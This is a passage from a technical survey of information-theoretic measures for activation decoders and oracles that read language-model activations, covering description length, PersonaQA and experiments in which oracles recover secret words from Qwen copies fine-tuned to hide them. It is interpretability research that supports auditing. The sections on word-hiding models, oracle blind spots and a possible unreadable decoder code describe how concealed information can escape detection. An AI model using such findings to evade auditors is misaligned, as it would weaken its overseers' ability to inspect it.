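$$\mathrm{EDL}=L_{\text{online}}-nL_{\text{test}}$$

They interpret *excess description length* as the predictive information that the model has learned from its training data and can apply to new data. It is never larger than the surplus, because a trained model's loss cannot be lower than the best achievable loss. In the example it is $3{,}300-2{,}200=1{,}100$ bits with true activations and $4{,}760-4{,}300=460$ bits with shuffled ones. The difference is the 640 bits by which the gap in codelength fell short of the gap in final loss.

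Excess description length is non-negative on average if the training examples are independent draws and no training step is expected to increase the loss on new data. Donoway and colleagues list the ways the second condition can fail, including large learning rates that make the loss oscillate and training long after the model has begun to overfit. Training a LoRA for many passes over a hundred texts could easily lead to this kind of overfitting. If the shuffled decoder's test loss rose to 50 bits, its excess description length would be −240 bits. Independence can also fail, for example if many of the activations come from the same few documents.

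Dividing by the number of examples, scored tokens or trainable parameters makes datasets and models easier to compare. For the true activations, this gives 11 bits per text, 0.55 bits per token and, with ten million LoRA parameters, 0.00011 bits per parameter. These averages can hide learning that matters only for a few inputs. If a decoder saves 30 bits on each question about hidden goals, and these questions make up 2 percent of the data, the average improvement is only 0.6 bits per text.

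A higher excess description length does not always mean that the decoder has learned more. The layer with a codelength of 4,350 bits has an excess of 2,150 bits, almost twice that of the first layer, because its decoder learned more slowly, although both decoders predict new texts equally well. Donoway and colleagues accept that the excess depends on the training algorithm and recommend keeping the algorithm fixed. In this example it is fixed, and the activations alone cause the difference, so researchers also need to report the final losses.

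### Random labels and answer formats

If labels are random, nothing learned from the training set helps with new data, and Donoway and colleagues show that the expected excess is zero. They assume that the model starts close to the best possible prediction, which for random labels is a uniform guess. A pretrained decoder may start far from it. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) trained adapters on sequences of random tokens. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, training reduced the codelength of unseen random sequences from 1,068 to about 840 bits. The adapter had learned what random tokens look like in general, which alone would give a positive excess.

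The 460 bits for shuffled activations similarly come from what the decoder learned about the reference texts, such as their style and most common answers. Zero is therefore the wrong baseline for a decoder that writes sentences.

Format also affects the learning curve. If every reference text begins "The answer is", the decoder learns this from a handful of examples, and the early blocks take fewer bits to encode before it has got any better at reading activations. Donoway and colleagues advise scoring only the answer tokens or converting all outputs to a standard format. This is simple for a secret word, but a free description may have no separate answer part, and a decoder given true activations may save bits across many tokens.

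### Eliciting and teaching

Donoway and colleagues developed the measure to tell whether fine-tuning *elicits* a capability that the model already has or *teaches* it a new one. When fine-tuning elicits a capability, a single example can have a large effect. Suppose a decoder can already describe a speaker's persona, language, topic and mood from activations, but a vague question doesn't specify which one to describe. After training on one reference text, "Like a pirate", the decoder can describe the persona in every later example. The excess per example should then fall as the dataset grows, because further examples add less and less.

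Teaching can have the opposite pattern at first. If a decoder has to learn separately how each of 20 secret words appears in activations, it needs about 72 randomly drawn examples on average to see every word. Until then, each new word takes many bits to encode, and the test loss stays high. Donoway and colleagues show with a similar model that the excess per example can rise before it levels off.

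The companion empirical paper, *Bits That Count* (2026), found these patterns in several families of language models, on tasks that included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and in many cases one example containing a few bits of information recovered a large part of the maximum. In their summary of the experiments, Donoway and colleagues also report that first teaching a model multiplication in another notation changed a later multiplication task from teaching to elicitation and lowered the information thresholds by a factor of about 10 to 100. Randomly permuting the labels reduced the excess to nearly zero.

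In the experiments, LoRA also began to do worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter for elicitation and at more than 1 bit for teaching. The decoder in the example, at 0.00011 bits per trainable parameter, is far below both thresholds. An earlier paper, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

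None of these experiments used a decoder that reads activations, so we don't know which pattern such a decoder would follow. Patching sometimes works without training, which suggests that language models can already read some activations. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models trained to describe their own internal features matched a nearest-neighbor baseline with 0.8 percent of the baseline's training data. This is consistent with training mostly eliciting an existing ability, but the difference may partly reflect how slowly nearest-neighbor methods learn, and the comparison was not made in bits. Measuring excess description length on training sets of increasing size would be a more direct test.

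### Epiplexity and what the decoder memorizes

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, measure the structure in data by the length of the program in their shortest time-limited description. They call this length *epiplexity* and estimate it for a trained neural network from the online code:

$$|P|\approx\sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)}-\log_2\frac{1}{P_M(Z_i)}\right]$$

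Here $Z_i$ is the training item at step $i$, $P_i$ is the model just before it trains on that item, and $P_M$ is the final model. This quantity is the area between the training loss curve and its final level.

The formula resembles excess description length, but it applies the final model to the training data. The two agree if the model sees each item once and does not overfit. They can differ greatly if the decoder has memorized its training texts. Suppose that after many passes both decoders in the example have a loss of 5 bits on their training texts, and that the best achievable losses are 20 and 41.

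| Subtracted from the codelength (invented numbers) | True activations | Shuffled activations |
|---|---|---|
| Best achievable loss (surplus) | 1,300 | 660 |
| Final loss on new texts (excess) | 1,100 | 460 |
| Final loss on training texts | 2,800 | 4,260 |

With the last subtraction, the shuffled decoder appears to have learned more, because it has to memorize details that the other decoder can read from the activations. Memorizing them doesn't help with new texts. Yang and colleagues call this last quantity the *prequential regret*. They prove that, when a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper bound on the description length of its trained weights. On two standard image datasets, regret had a positive correlation of at least 0.9 with the gap between training and test performance. Regret is therefore a reasonable measure of all the information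 stored in a decoder's weights, but not of how well the decoder has learned to read activations.

Finzi and colleagues call their estimate "not rigorous" for two reasons. First, the online codelength and the final model's codelength are only upper bounds on the ideal lengths, so subtracting one from the other need not give a bound on the difference between the ideal lengths. Second, the argument shows that a short program for the model exists, but not that the program runs within the time limit.

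Their stricter alternative, requential coding, trains a student model on synthetic data drawn from a teacher model. Each step adds about as many bits as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's predictions and the student's, so the total is the length of an explicit code for the student. Requential coding typically takes 2 to 10 times as long to compute as the simpler estimate. The simpler estimate was usually several times larger, though the two correlated well across the datasets they tried. They recommend the simpler one for rough rankings.

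Most of their experiments use models trained from scratch. Their definition also allows the observer to hold a fixed string, such as a pretrained model, which would formally correspond to Bob's free decoder, but they leave that case for later work.

### Data order, blocks and learning rate

The choice of blocks affects the result in the example. If Alice and Bob trained only once, after the first ten texts, the other 90 would take 40 bits each with true activations and 50 with shuffled ones. The totals would be 4,200 and 5,120 bits, and the gap would shrink from 1,460 to 920 bits. Smaller blocks let the decoder use what it has learned sooner, but they require more training. Sending the texts one at a time would require training 99 decoders on a combined 4,950 texts, compared with 50 texts for the three blocks.

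Voita and Titov roughly doubled the amount of data at each step, from 0.1 percent of the dataset to 100 percent. The training sets for their ten probes add up to about one full dataset, so computing the online code takes little more compute than training one additional probe. Donoway and colleagues avoid retraining by training continuously and recording the loss on each batch just before the model learns from it, so an ordinary training log is enough. The two procedures can give different totals for the same data, because a decoder that has seen each text once has usually learned less than one that has trained on the same texts repeatedly.

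The order of the examples matters most when the dataset is small. If the first ten texts all concern personas, the second block may take more bits to encode for that reason alone. Randomizing the order does not change the expected total, but individual totals vary, so true and shuffled runs should use the same orders, and researchers should report the spread. The order of information within each example can also matter. When Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games, putting the final board position before the moves made the games harder to predict but increased their estimated epiplexity. Similarly, the codelength of a reference text could depend on whether the answer comes before or after the explanation.

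A high learning rate can produce a better final decoder but poor early predictions, which lengthen the code. Researchers may try several rates and keep the shortest code, provided that Alice also tells Bob which rate to use. With 16 candidates, this takes four bits. The comparison with the shuffled run is fair only if researchers also choose that run's rate from the same candidates.

The amount of data can determine what the decoder learns. Marty and colleagues model a learner as choosing the predictor that minimizes the sum of its own description length and the bits needed to encode the data with it. Suppose that always giving the most common answer to each question takes 50 bits to describe and uses 10 extra bits per text, while reading the activations takes 650 bits to describe and uses 2 extra bits per text. Reading the activations then gives the shorter total code only with more than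 75 texts. Neural networks trained on artificially colored and marked digits switched from simple to complex features in the order the model predicted. A small gap in codelength on a hundred texts may therefore mean that the decoder has seen too few texts for using the activations to shorten the total code.

All these checks take little computation for classifier probes. For a decoder, running five random orders with both true and shuffled activations, and training a final decoder for each of the ten combinations, would take about as much computation as 20 full training runs.

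## Controlled experiments on where a decoder's answers come from

If a decoder predicts a reference text better with real activations than with shuffled ones, it has used some information in the real activations. But it may have used only a name and supplied the rest from its own knowledge. To find out where an answer came from, researchers vary one possible source and hold the others fixed. They have varied the target model's weights, the text it receives, the facts it has learned and the decoder's training.

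### A language model as its own probe

Two years before the first activation decoders, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) used GPT-2 as its own probe in *Probing via Prompting*. They gave it a sentence followed by one of the sentence's words. They kept GPT-2's 117 million weights fixed and trained up to 200 vectors, placed in front of the text, to steer it toward the right grammatical label. They expected this method to have little capacity to learn the task by itself because it had no separate classifier.

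A logistic regression on the last layer's activations and a multilayer perceptron on a mixture of all layers served as comparison probes. The experiment was then repeated on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing about grammar. The table gives the percentage of words that each probe tagged correctly.

| Probe | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, random tags | Selectivity | Random GPT-2, real tags | Random GPT-2, random tags |
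|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |
| Always the most common tag | 12.58 | 6.58 | | 12.58 | 6.58 |

Selectivity and the random-model test both aim to measure how much a probe learns by itself, but the prompt is the worst of the three probes by selectivity and the best by the random-model test. It did best on the random model because it was barely more accurate than always guessing the most common tag, while the perceptron tagged nearly half of the words correctly.

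Li, Cotterell and Sachan use the last column to explain the conflict. The prompt's accuracy on random tags fell from 74.48 to 7.66 percent when GPT-2's weights were random, so accuracy on a control task depends on the activations as well as on the probe. Trained activations may make it easier to identify the word and look up its random tag.

The random model is not a clean test of a prompt either. A perceptron is a separate network that works equally well whichever model supplies the activations. A prompt relies on GPT-2's layers to do the computing, so random weights disable the probe as well as the activations. In terms of log loss, the comparison is

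$$H_{V'}(T\mid R')-H_V(T\mid R)$$

where $R'$ is the random model's activation and $V'$ is the set of predictors that prompts can form from a random GPT-2. The activations and the predictive family change together. Li, Cotterell and Sachan suggest something similar, that noise in the random model stops the prompt from learning. An activation decoder avoids this problem, since researchers can randomize the target model and leave the decoder intact, although the decoder would then receive activations unlike any in its training data.

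Accuracy also doesn't capture everything a probe learned. In named entity labeling, the prompt on the random model scored 15.91 percent, exactly the frequency of the most common label. It may have learned only that frequency, or it may also have learned to shift its probabilities sensibly from one phrase to the next without ever changing its top answer, which only log loss would show.

### Answering from the input text

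Li and colleagues, whose example of Alice illustrated privileged information, tested modern decoders on six kinds of factual question that earlier studies had used. In one, the target model processes a text about New Zealand's fifty-cent coin, and the decoder has to name the country's currency. They compared four ways of answering, always with copies of Llama 3.1 8B:

- A decoder fine-tuned on *LatentQA* received the activations of all input tokens from one layer.
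- An untrained decoder received the last token's activation by patching.
- An ordinary copy of the model received the input text and the question, without activations. This is the input-only baseline.
- Another ordinary copy received a reconstruction of the input text. To produce it, Li and colleagues had trained a separate model on 8.8 million web passages to recover a text from its layer-15 activations.

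The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For the two decoders, it is an average over the first 15 layers of the target model.

| Question | Number of examples | Fine-tuned decoder | Patching | Input text | Reconstructed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 128 | 79 | 31 | 82 | 82 |
| Country a food comes from | 36 | 45 | 21 | 58 | 59 |
| Position an athlete plays | 1,344 | 66 | 41 | 59 | 58 |
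| Sport an athlete plays | 1,088 | 84 | 73 | 76 | 76 |
| Company behind a product | 864 | 67 | 32 | 67 | 68 |
| Constellation of a star | 176 | 41 | 28 | 43 | 42 |
| Average of the six | | 64 | 38 | 64 | 64 |

On average, the fine-tuned decoder did no better than a model that had only the text. With Ministral, another eight-billion-parameter model, the decoder scored 61 percent and the text-only model scored 68. The decoder was significantly better on the two questions about athletes, but that may be because an answer counted only if it appeared within the first 20 tokens, and only the decoder had been trained to answer briefly. The text-only model matched the decoder on average despite this disadvantage, so a high score on these questions is not evidence of privileged information.

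The patching scores are much less certain. Li and colleagues patched each activation into each of the decoder's 32 layers in turn, and counted a question as correct if any of the 32 outputs contained the answer. When they ran the same evaluation sequentially instead of in parallel, the average score rose from 38 to 49 percent.

The input-only baseline estimates

$$H_V(Y\mid X)-H_V(Y\mid R)$$

Unlike conditional V-information, this difference doesn't involve a model that sees both the text and the activation, so the activation may add information even when the scores are equal. Suppose a model given the text and a model given the activation each answer 64 of 100 questions correctly. If they succeed on the same 64, the activation may add nothing. But they could overlap on as few as 28, and a decoder with both inputs might then answer all 100. Testing such a decoder and comparing its log loss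 with the text-only model's would show whether the activation adds information.

No score on these questions, not even log loss, can show whether the answer came from the target model or the decoder. The answer is a fact about the world, such as that New Zealand uses the dollar, and the decoder, a copy of the target model, can already produce it on its own.

A decoder's answers also come from the wording of the question. Li and colleagues found that rephrasing the questions without changing their meaning lowered the fine-tuned decoder's score by 4.4 percentage points on average. Misleading questions hurt performance more. When the question about the fifty-cent coin added that the currency must be the shekel, the decoder answered that it was "indeed the Shekel". It correctly answered the New Zealand dollar when the question only tentatively suggested the forint.

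### What text inversion establishes

The reconstructed texts were nearly verbatim when the reconstruction model had the activations of every token. They scored 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share. The best score from the last token's activation alone was 13. One reconstruction from the last token turned "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", which keeps the structure and the topic but not the place.

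Even with these poor reconstructions, an ordinary model answered between 5 and 49 percent of the questions correctly, depending on the type. Patching the same layer's activation into a single layer of the decoder produced correct answers to between 6 and 16 percent.

These results establish that a decoder *could* answer by recovering the text. They do not establish that the fine-tuned decoder does so. The reconstruction model trained on 8.8 million passages with the sole aim of recovering text, whereas *LatentQA* is a far smaller dataset with a different aim. If $\hat X$ is the reconstructed text, the experiment estimates

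$$H_V(Y\mid\hat X)-H_V(Y\mid R)$$

The reconstruction cannot contain more Shannon information than the activations, but it can be easier for a language model to use, which would make the difference negative. A clearly positive difference would mean the decoder gets something from the activations that the reconstruction has lost. Both scores were 64 percent, which gives no sign of this, although the reconstructed text went to a model with different training.

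A better text baseline would have the same training as the decoder. Bauer and colleagues tried this early in their project by training a model on the oracle's task with the preceding text in place of the activations. It performed about as well as the oracle, but they were not sure enough of the result to treat it as strong evidence. They add that even if the two performed equally well, oracles would still be useful for finding out what a particular activation contains or for auditing a model that training has changed, but not for monitoring a model whose text is already available.

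In one task, the oracle had to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. It averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when given only the final activation. With the last 50 activations, its average rose to 2.10, which was higher than Qwen3-8B's score with the full text. But Qwen3-8B had no training for this kind of question, so the oracle's advantage may come from its fine-tuning.

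### Facts that only the target model has learned

To find out whose knowledge a decoder uses, Li and colleagues taught the target model facts that the decoder could not know. Their dataset, PersonaQA, describes 72 made-up people, each with a country and a favorite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They fine-tuned the target model on about 36,000 biographies and interviews of these people, and gave the decoder no training on them. The dataset has three versions:

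- *Plausible* facts match the stereotypes that go with a name. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket.
- *Shuffled* facts belong to other people in the dataset, so that Aziz comes from France and likes skiing.
- *Invented* facts use made-up words for everything. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

The target model then received only a sentence such as "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the decoder had to complete phrases about that person, such as "The country of origin for...". The table shows the percentage of correct answers with Llama for the input-only baseline and the fine-tuned decoder.

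| Attribute | Plausible, text only | Plausible, decoder | Shuffled, text only | Shuffled, decoder | Invented, decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 36 | 72 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Food | 13 | 19 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Drink | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Music genre | 9 | 33 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Sport | 22 | 29 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Board game | 11 | 42 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The test with shuffled facts shows that the decoder mostly inferred its answers from people's names, although with plausible facts it appears to extract much of what the target model has learned. When the decoder was given activations from a target model that had learned the shuffled facts, it named the right country for 3 percent of the people. Li and colleagues also scored the same kind of answers against the plausible facts, which this target model had never seen, and 94 percent were correct. The decoder evidently got the name from the activations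 and a likely country from its own knowledge.

Patching scored higher on shuffled sports and board games, at 24 and 27 percent, but it had 32 attempts at each question. A text-only model with 32 attempts got 19 percent on both, so most of the apparent success came from repeated guessing.

The shuffled version comes close to measuring conditional V-information without giving the decoder the text separately. A name no longer helps to predict a person's facts, so an observer with the text can do little better than guess from the overall frequencies. In the plausible version the text does help, so a decoder's score mixes information from the text with information from the representation.

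### Other explanations for the zeros

A decoder can score zero on invented facts for several reasons, so this result is not decisive. The facts may have been in the target model's weights but not in its activations. When Li and colleagues prompted the target model directly with text like "Gravos Brixuna is from", it got between 50 and 92 percent of the answer tokens right, depending on the attribute. The sentence "My name is Gravos Brixuna" does not require the model to recall a country, so it may never have done so.

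The decoder had also never seen a word like "Zephyrball". To answer correctly, it would have had to spell the word out from activations, without any training on activations from the fine-tuned target model. Accuracy does not measure partial success here. If the right activation raised the probability of "Zephyrball" from $2^{-40}$ to $2^{-30}$, the word's code length would fall by ten bits, but accuracy would still be zero.

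Li and colleagues tested one of these explanations by teaching the decoder about the invented world. They created 200 people, with at most ten possible answers for each attribute. They trained the target model on all 200 people and the decoder on 160 of them, then trained the decoder on *LatentQA* as before. On the remaining 40 people, the fine-tuned decoder now averaged 24 percent over the six attributes, and patching averaged 35 percent.

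Li and colleagues take this as a sign that a decoder may need to share the target model's knowledge. But the decoder had learned nothing about these 40 people, so shared facts cannot explain its answers. It had learned which answers were possible. There were at most ten, so always giving the most common one would be right at least 10 percent of the time.

They next gave the same decoder activations from an ordinary Llama model that had not been trained on the invented world. The decoder averaged 27 percent, and patching averaged 37. They argue that a faithful decoder would have scored zero, so this one must have stated facts that only it had learned. That is possible, and it would be a serious failing in a tool for reading another model's knowledge, but guessing common answers would also score well above zero. Before the decoder learned to read activations, it had recalled facts about its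 own 160 people much better when asked directly, with 66 to 97 percent of answer tokens correct on every attribute except country. If it had recognized the names and recalled the facts here, we would expect a score closer to that range.

The two runs together give a more useful comparison. The decoder is the same and the kind of question is the same, but one target model knows the facts and the other does not. The difference

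$$H_V(Y\mid R_{\text{ignorant}})-H_V(Y\mid R_{\text{informed}})$$

is the amount that the target model's learning adds for this family of decoders. In accuracy it is about zero, or slightly negative. Accuracy may well be too coarse to detect a small effect. With ten equally common answers, guessing costs 3.32 bits. A decoder that always gave the right answer a probability of 0.2 and some wrong answer 0.3 would need only 2.32 bits, a saving of one bit, while getting every question wrong.

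Li and colleagues also trained a logistic regression to check that the facts were in the activations. It averaged 25 percent, about the same as the decoder, but this probe is too weak to show the most that could be read from the activations. It had 160 training examples, or about 16 for each answer, with 4,096 numbers in each activation, and it was trained for only five iterations. It was tested on 40 people, so the standard error of a score near 25 percent is about 7 points. It also used only the last token's activation at layer 15. A better probe would help show whether the decoders failed to read facts that were in the activations or the facts weren't there.

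A decoder from another model family can help separate the two models' knowledge only if it reads the target's activations accurately. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it scored between 0 and 20 percent on the six ordinary factual questions, too low to reveal much about the information in those activations. Llama's own decoder had scored 41 to 84 percent on the same questions.

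### Activation oracles on PersonaQA

Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the shuffled dataset, with 100 people and 50,000 training texts, because the original was not public. They trained each oracle on activations from an original model and then used it, without further training, on a copy that had learned the shuffled facts. On three open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, the oracles answered about 14 percent of open questions correctly, compared with about 5 percent for untrained decoders. On Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy reached 35 percent.

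These results are better evidence of privileged information than anything in the original PersonaQA study. Many answers are correct for only three to five of the 100 people, so always giving one of those answers would be right 3 to 5 percent of the time. Always naming a popular sport or board game would be right more often, so the right baseline is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer to each question. An even better baseline would be the same oracle's accuracy on the same names with activations from the original model, which has not learned the facts.

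The oracles had much more varied training than the *LatentQA* decoder, but the target models may also explain part of the improvement. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned their target models on conversations in which the user gives a name and the assistant replies with a biography. These models may therefore have learned to prepare the biography as soon as a name appears, which would put more of the facts into the activations of "My name is Maria Silva".

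The target model's own answers do not set a clear upper limit on an oracle's accuracy either. The fine-tuned models answered more than 80 percent of open questions correctly, but only about 55 percent of yes-or-no questions about the same facts, where guessing would get 50 percent. The oracles for Llama and Qwen did better than the target models on the yes-or-no questions. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the activations may not represent the facts robustly, and that the oracles may reach information that the target models struggle to use.

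### Fixed tokens and fixed texts

Another approach is to keep the tokens fixed and change the context before them. Bauer and colleagues include such a test, called "Not Just Reading Tokens", in their benchmark for oracles. It gives the oracle activations from the same tokens in different contexts and checks whether its answers differ meaningfully. An oracle that only identifies the word "light" would describe it the same way after "she turned off the" as after "they". Bauer and colleagues report that their new training method significantly improves results on this test, which they consider one of their most promising evaluations.

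If $W$ stands for the tokens whose activations the oracle receives, the test concerns

$$H_V(Y\mid W)-H_V(Y\mid W,R)$$

which is the information that the activations add to those tokens. The comparison does not include the earlier context. An oracle could pass by recovering "she turned off the" from the activation and working out that "light" is a noun, so the test excludes the crudest kind of text inversion but not inversion in general.

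The answers can also differ without being right. An oracle that called the first "light" a verb and the second a noun would be sensitive to the activations but wrong both times. With a reference text for each context, researchers could test whether the oracle responds in the right direction by checking that each text is more probable with its own context's activations than with the other's. This test would not measure the amount of information, because swapped activations, like shuffled ones, can make a decoder confidently wrong.

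Bersia and Gaintseva keep the entire text fixed and vary the model. They fine-tune copies of Qwen3-8B, each to hide one of five words: "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book". In one condition, every copy processes the same request for a hint, followed by the same neutral reply, such as "Okay, got it." An input-only baseline must give the same prediction for all five hidden words, so activations can save at most $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits. Text inversion can save none of these bits, because the text is the same for every copy.

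An oracle trained only on the original Qwen model recovered the hidden word well from copies fine-tuned to give hints. This is the clearest case of privileged information among these experiments, though the oracle may be detecting a permanent mark of fine-tuning rather than something the copy computes at that moment. A linear probe told the copies apart with at least 98 percent accuracy even when they were answering unrelated questions, such as "What is 15 times 27?"

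### When the decoder is at fault

Bersia and Gaintseva also trained oracles on activations from the word-hiding copies. All the oracles had the same training questions and answers, and differed only in which model supplied the activations. An oracle trained on the copy that hides "leaf" was especially bad at finding that word, though one might expect the opposite. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each kind of oracle found the hidden word, for copies fine-tuned only on the hint-giving task. The last column also includes close associations, such as "foliage" for "leaf".

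| Source of the oracle's training activations | Exact word | Exact word or close association |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94 | 99 |
| Copy that hides a different word | 71 | 86 |
| Copy that hides the same word | 35 | 51 |

A likely reason is that the oracle learned to ignore the hidden word, because the word left a trace in every training activation but was never the answer to a question.

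All three kinds of oracle receive the same activations in this test. The information in the activations therefore cancels when we subtract one oracle's log loss from another's:

$$H_{\text{same}}(Y\mid R)-H_{\text{original}}(Y\mid R)=D_{\text{same}}-D_{\text{original}}$$

Here each $D$ is that oracle's divergence, so the fall from 94 to 35 percent is entirely a failure of the decoder. The fall does not lower the V-information of the activations either, because all the oracles belong to one family, LoRA versions of the same model with the same rank. But a researcher who had only the worst oracle could easily conclude that the activations did not contain the word.

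The hidden word also seems to still be represented inside the failing oracles. In the condition where the copies give hints, a linear probe on a late layer of the "leaf" oracle identified the word 93 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for the oracle trained on the original model. These probes may partly rely on features of individual copies of Qwen, since the same copies supplied both training and test examples.

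Bersia and Gaintseva's intervention is more convincing. They removed the LoRA changes only from layers 18 to 23 of each failing oracle. The average probability of the hidden word rose by a factor of 1.5 to 3 in all five oracles. The injected activations were unchanged, so the information must have been available to the oracle.

On hints about "leaf", the oracle trained on the original model gave its top answer an average probability of 0.80 and the word "leaf" 0.63. The "leaf" oracle gave its top answer 0.86 on average but "leaf" only 0.28, so checking for low confidence would not have revealed the problem. If every case had these average probabilities, encoding "leaf" would take 0.67 bits with the first oracle and 1.84 bits with the second.

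The effect was smaller for copies that had learned to refuse requests for the word, and these copies were harder for every oracle to read. All the experiments used one base model and five words, so it is unclear how common such blind spots are in decoders trained for other purposes.

In another test, one copy of Qwen hid both "leaf" and "moon". When it gave hints, the oracle trained on the original model gave "leaf" an average probability of 0.060, and the "leaf" oracle gave it 0.011. At those probabilities, encoding the word takes 4.1 bits with the first oracle and 6.5 with the second. Accuracy on "leaf" could miss most of this difference, because both oracles gave "moon" a far higher probability.

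## How much information the generated text itself carries

In the measurements so far, researchers had a known correct answer and counted how many bits a decoder needed to predict it or how often the decoder's own answer matched it. When no reference text exists, researchers can instead measure how much a decoder's description helps a separate reader predict something about the target model or its input.

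### What a reader gains

Let $R$ be the activation, $Z$ the generated text and $Y$ the answer to a question. The reader sees the question and $Z$ but not $R$. If its average log loss is $H_q(Y\mid Z)$, then

$$H(Y)-H_q(Y\mid Z)\;\le\; I(Y;Z)\;\le\; I(Y;R)$$

The first inequality is the same lower bound as for probes. The second is the data-processing inequality, which applies if the decoder generates the text using only the activation and random sampling. In that case, the number of bits a reader saves is also a lower bound on the information the activation carries about the answer.

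The second inequality can fail if the decoder learns about the answer another way, such as from a hint in its prompt. This problem is severe when researchers evaluate rationales (the written explanations that people or models give for an answer), because the writer usually knows the answer already.

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, compare each rationale with a "vacuous" one that only restates the question and answer as a sentence. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, the vacuous rationale is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They fine-tune one model to predict the answer from the vacuous sentence $b$, and another to predict it from that sentence and the rationale $r$ together. The score is a pointwise form of conditional V-information:

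$$\mathrm{REV}=-\log g'[b](y)+\log g[r,b](y)$$

Human-written rationales averaged 1.39 on a set of questions about how one quantity affects another. They averaged only 0.08 on a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, because most of those rationales just fill in a template such as "A implies B".

A rationale can score high even when the answer it explains is wrong. The language model GPT-3 answered 77 percent of commonsense questions correctly and LaMDA 59 percent, but LaMDA's rationales scored higher on average, at 0.99 compared with 0.92 for GPT-3's. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their score does not account for whether a rationale is factual.

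The vacuous sentence also contains the answer, so a good model could read the answer there, and the rationale would then add nothing. Jiang and colleagues raise this objection and tested it with yes-or-no questions. One question asks whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human rationale lists facts, such as that people can ride horses, and the leaky one is "The answer is True." The uncorrected score in the table comes from a model trained on questions and rationales.

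| Rationale | REV | Uncorrected score | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | −0.038 | 0.121 | 0.115 |
| Facts and the answer | 0.145 | 0.673 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer restated | −0.005 | 0.505 | 0.043 |
| Answer alone | 0.147 | 0.673 | 0.038 |

The uncorrected score for the answer alone is close to 0.693 nats, the entropy of an evenly balanced yes-or-no answer. This is more than five times the score for the facts. REV also ranks the answer alone above the facts.

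RORA, the method from Jiang's group, first trains a small model on the rationales alone and finds the words that most affect its predictions. A second model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer, so that "True" and "False" both appear with the same question. The evaluator then trains on all the versions, with a penalty for relying on words that change between them, so adding the answer to the facts barely changes the score.

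This correction would be wrong for an activation decoder. If a target model is hiding a word, "The word is moon" is exactly the text that an auditor wants. What the score should exclude is anything the reader could have learned without the activation, such as the contents of the target model's input $X$. The suitable comparison is therefore

$$H_V(Y\mid X)-H_V(Y\mid X,Z)$$

which is zero for a description that merely quotes the input. Applying conditional V-information to generated descriptions in this way combines published definitions, and neither of the two papers on rationales does it.

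### Training a decoder by reconstruction

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began training their natural language autoencoders with a supervised stage called the warm start. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and summarize what a language model would probably use to predict the next words. The decoder learned to write this summary from the activation at the passage's last token. The reconstructor, a copy of the target model's layers up to the one under study, learned to predict the activation from the summary.

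The reinforcement learning that follows rewards descriptions that lead to a small squared error, while a penalty keeps the decoder close to the style it learned in the warm start. At each step, the reconstructor also learns to make better predictions from the new descriptions. The usual measure of progress is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

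where $\hat h$ is the prediction and $\bar h$ the mean activation. Always predicting the mean gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The warm start typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The descriptions also became more useful to a reader. Scores on five kinds of test, such as classifying the source text, improved during training for all three Claude target models. Some gains were small, such as the rise in classification from 83 to 86 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus had the lowest FVE of the three but the best results on four of the five tests, so a higher FVE for one target model than for another does not mean its descriptions are more useful. Fraser-Taliente's group adds that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all five tests, so they do not measure what the descriptions add to that input.

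The decoder and reconstructor could develop a code that people cannot read. To test this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs or translated them into French. Each change lowered FVE only slightly, which suggests that the reconstructor relied on the text's ordinary meaning rather than its exact wording.

The decoders often made false claims about the source text, and the rate stayed roughly constant during training. One description of a passage on Korean historical records, for instance, mentioned a chronicle that the passage never names. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several token positions were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim generally hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was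 true.

### From reconstruction error to bits

Suppose that the reconstructor gives a probability density $q(R\mid Z)$ for the activation instead of a single prediction. As with labels, its average log loss cannot be lower than the conditional entropy, so

$$I(R;Z)=H(R)-H(R\mid Z)\;\ge\;H(R)+\mathbb{E}[\log q(R\mid Z)]$$

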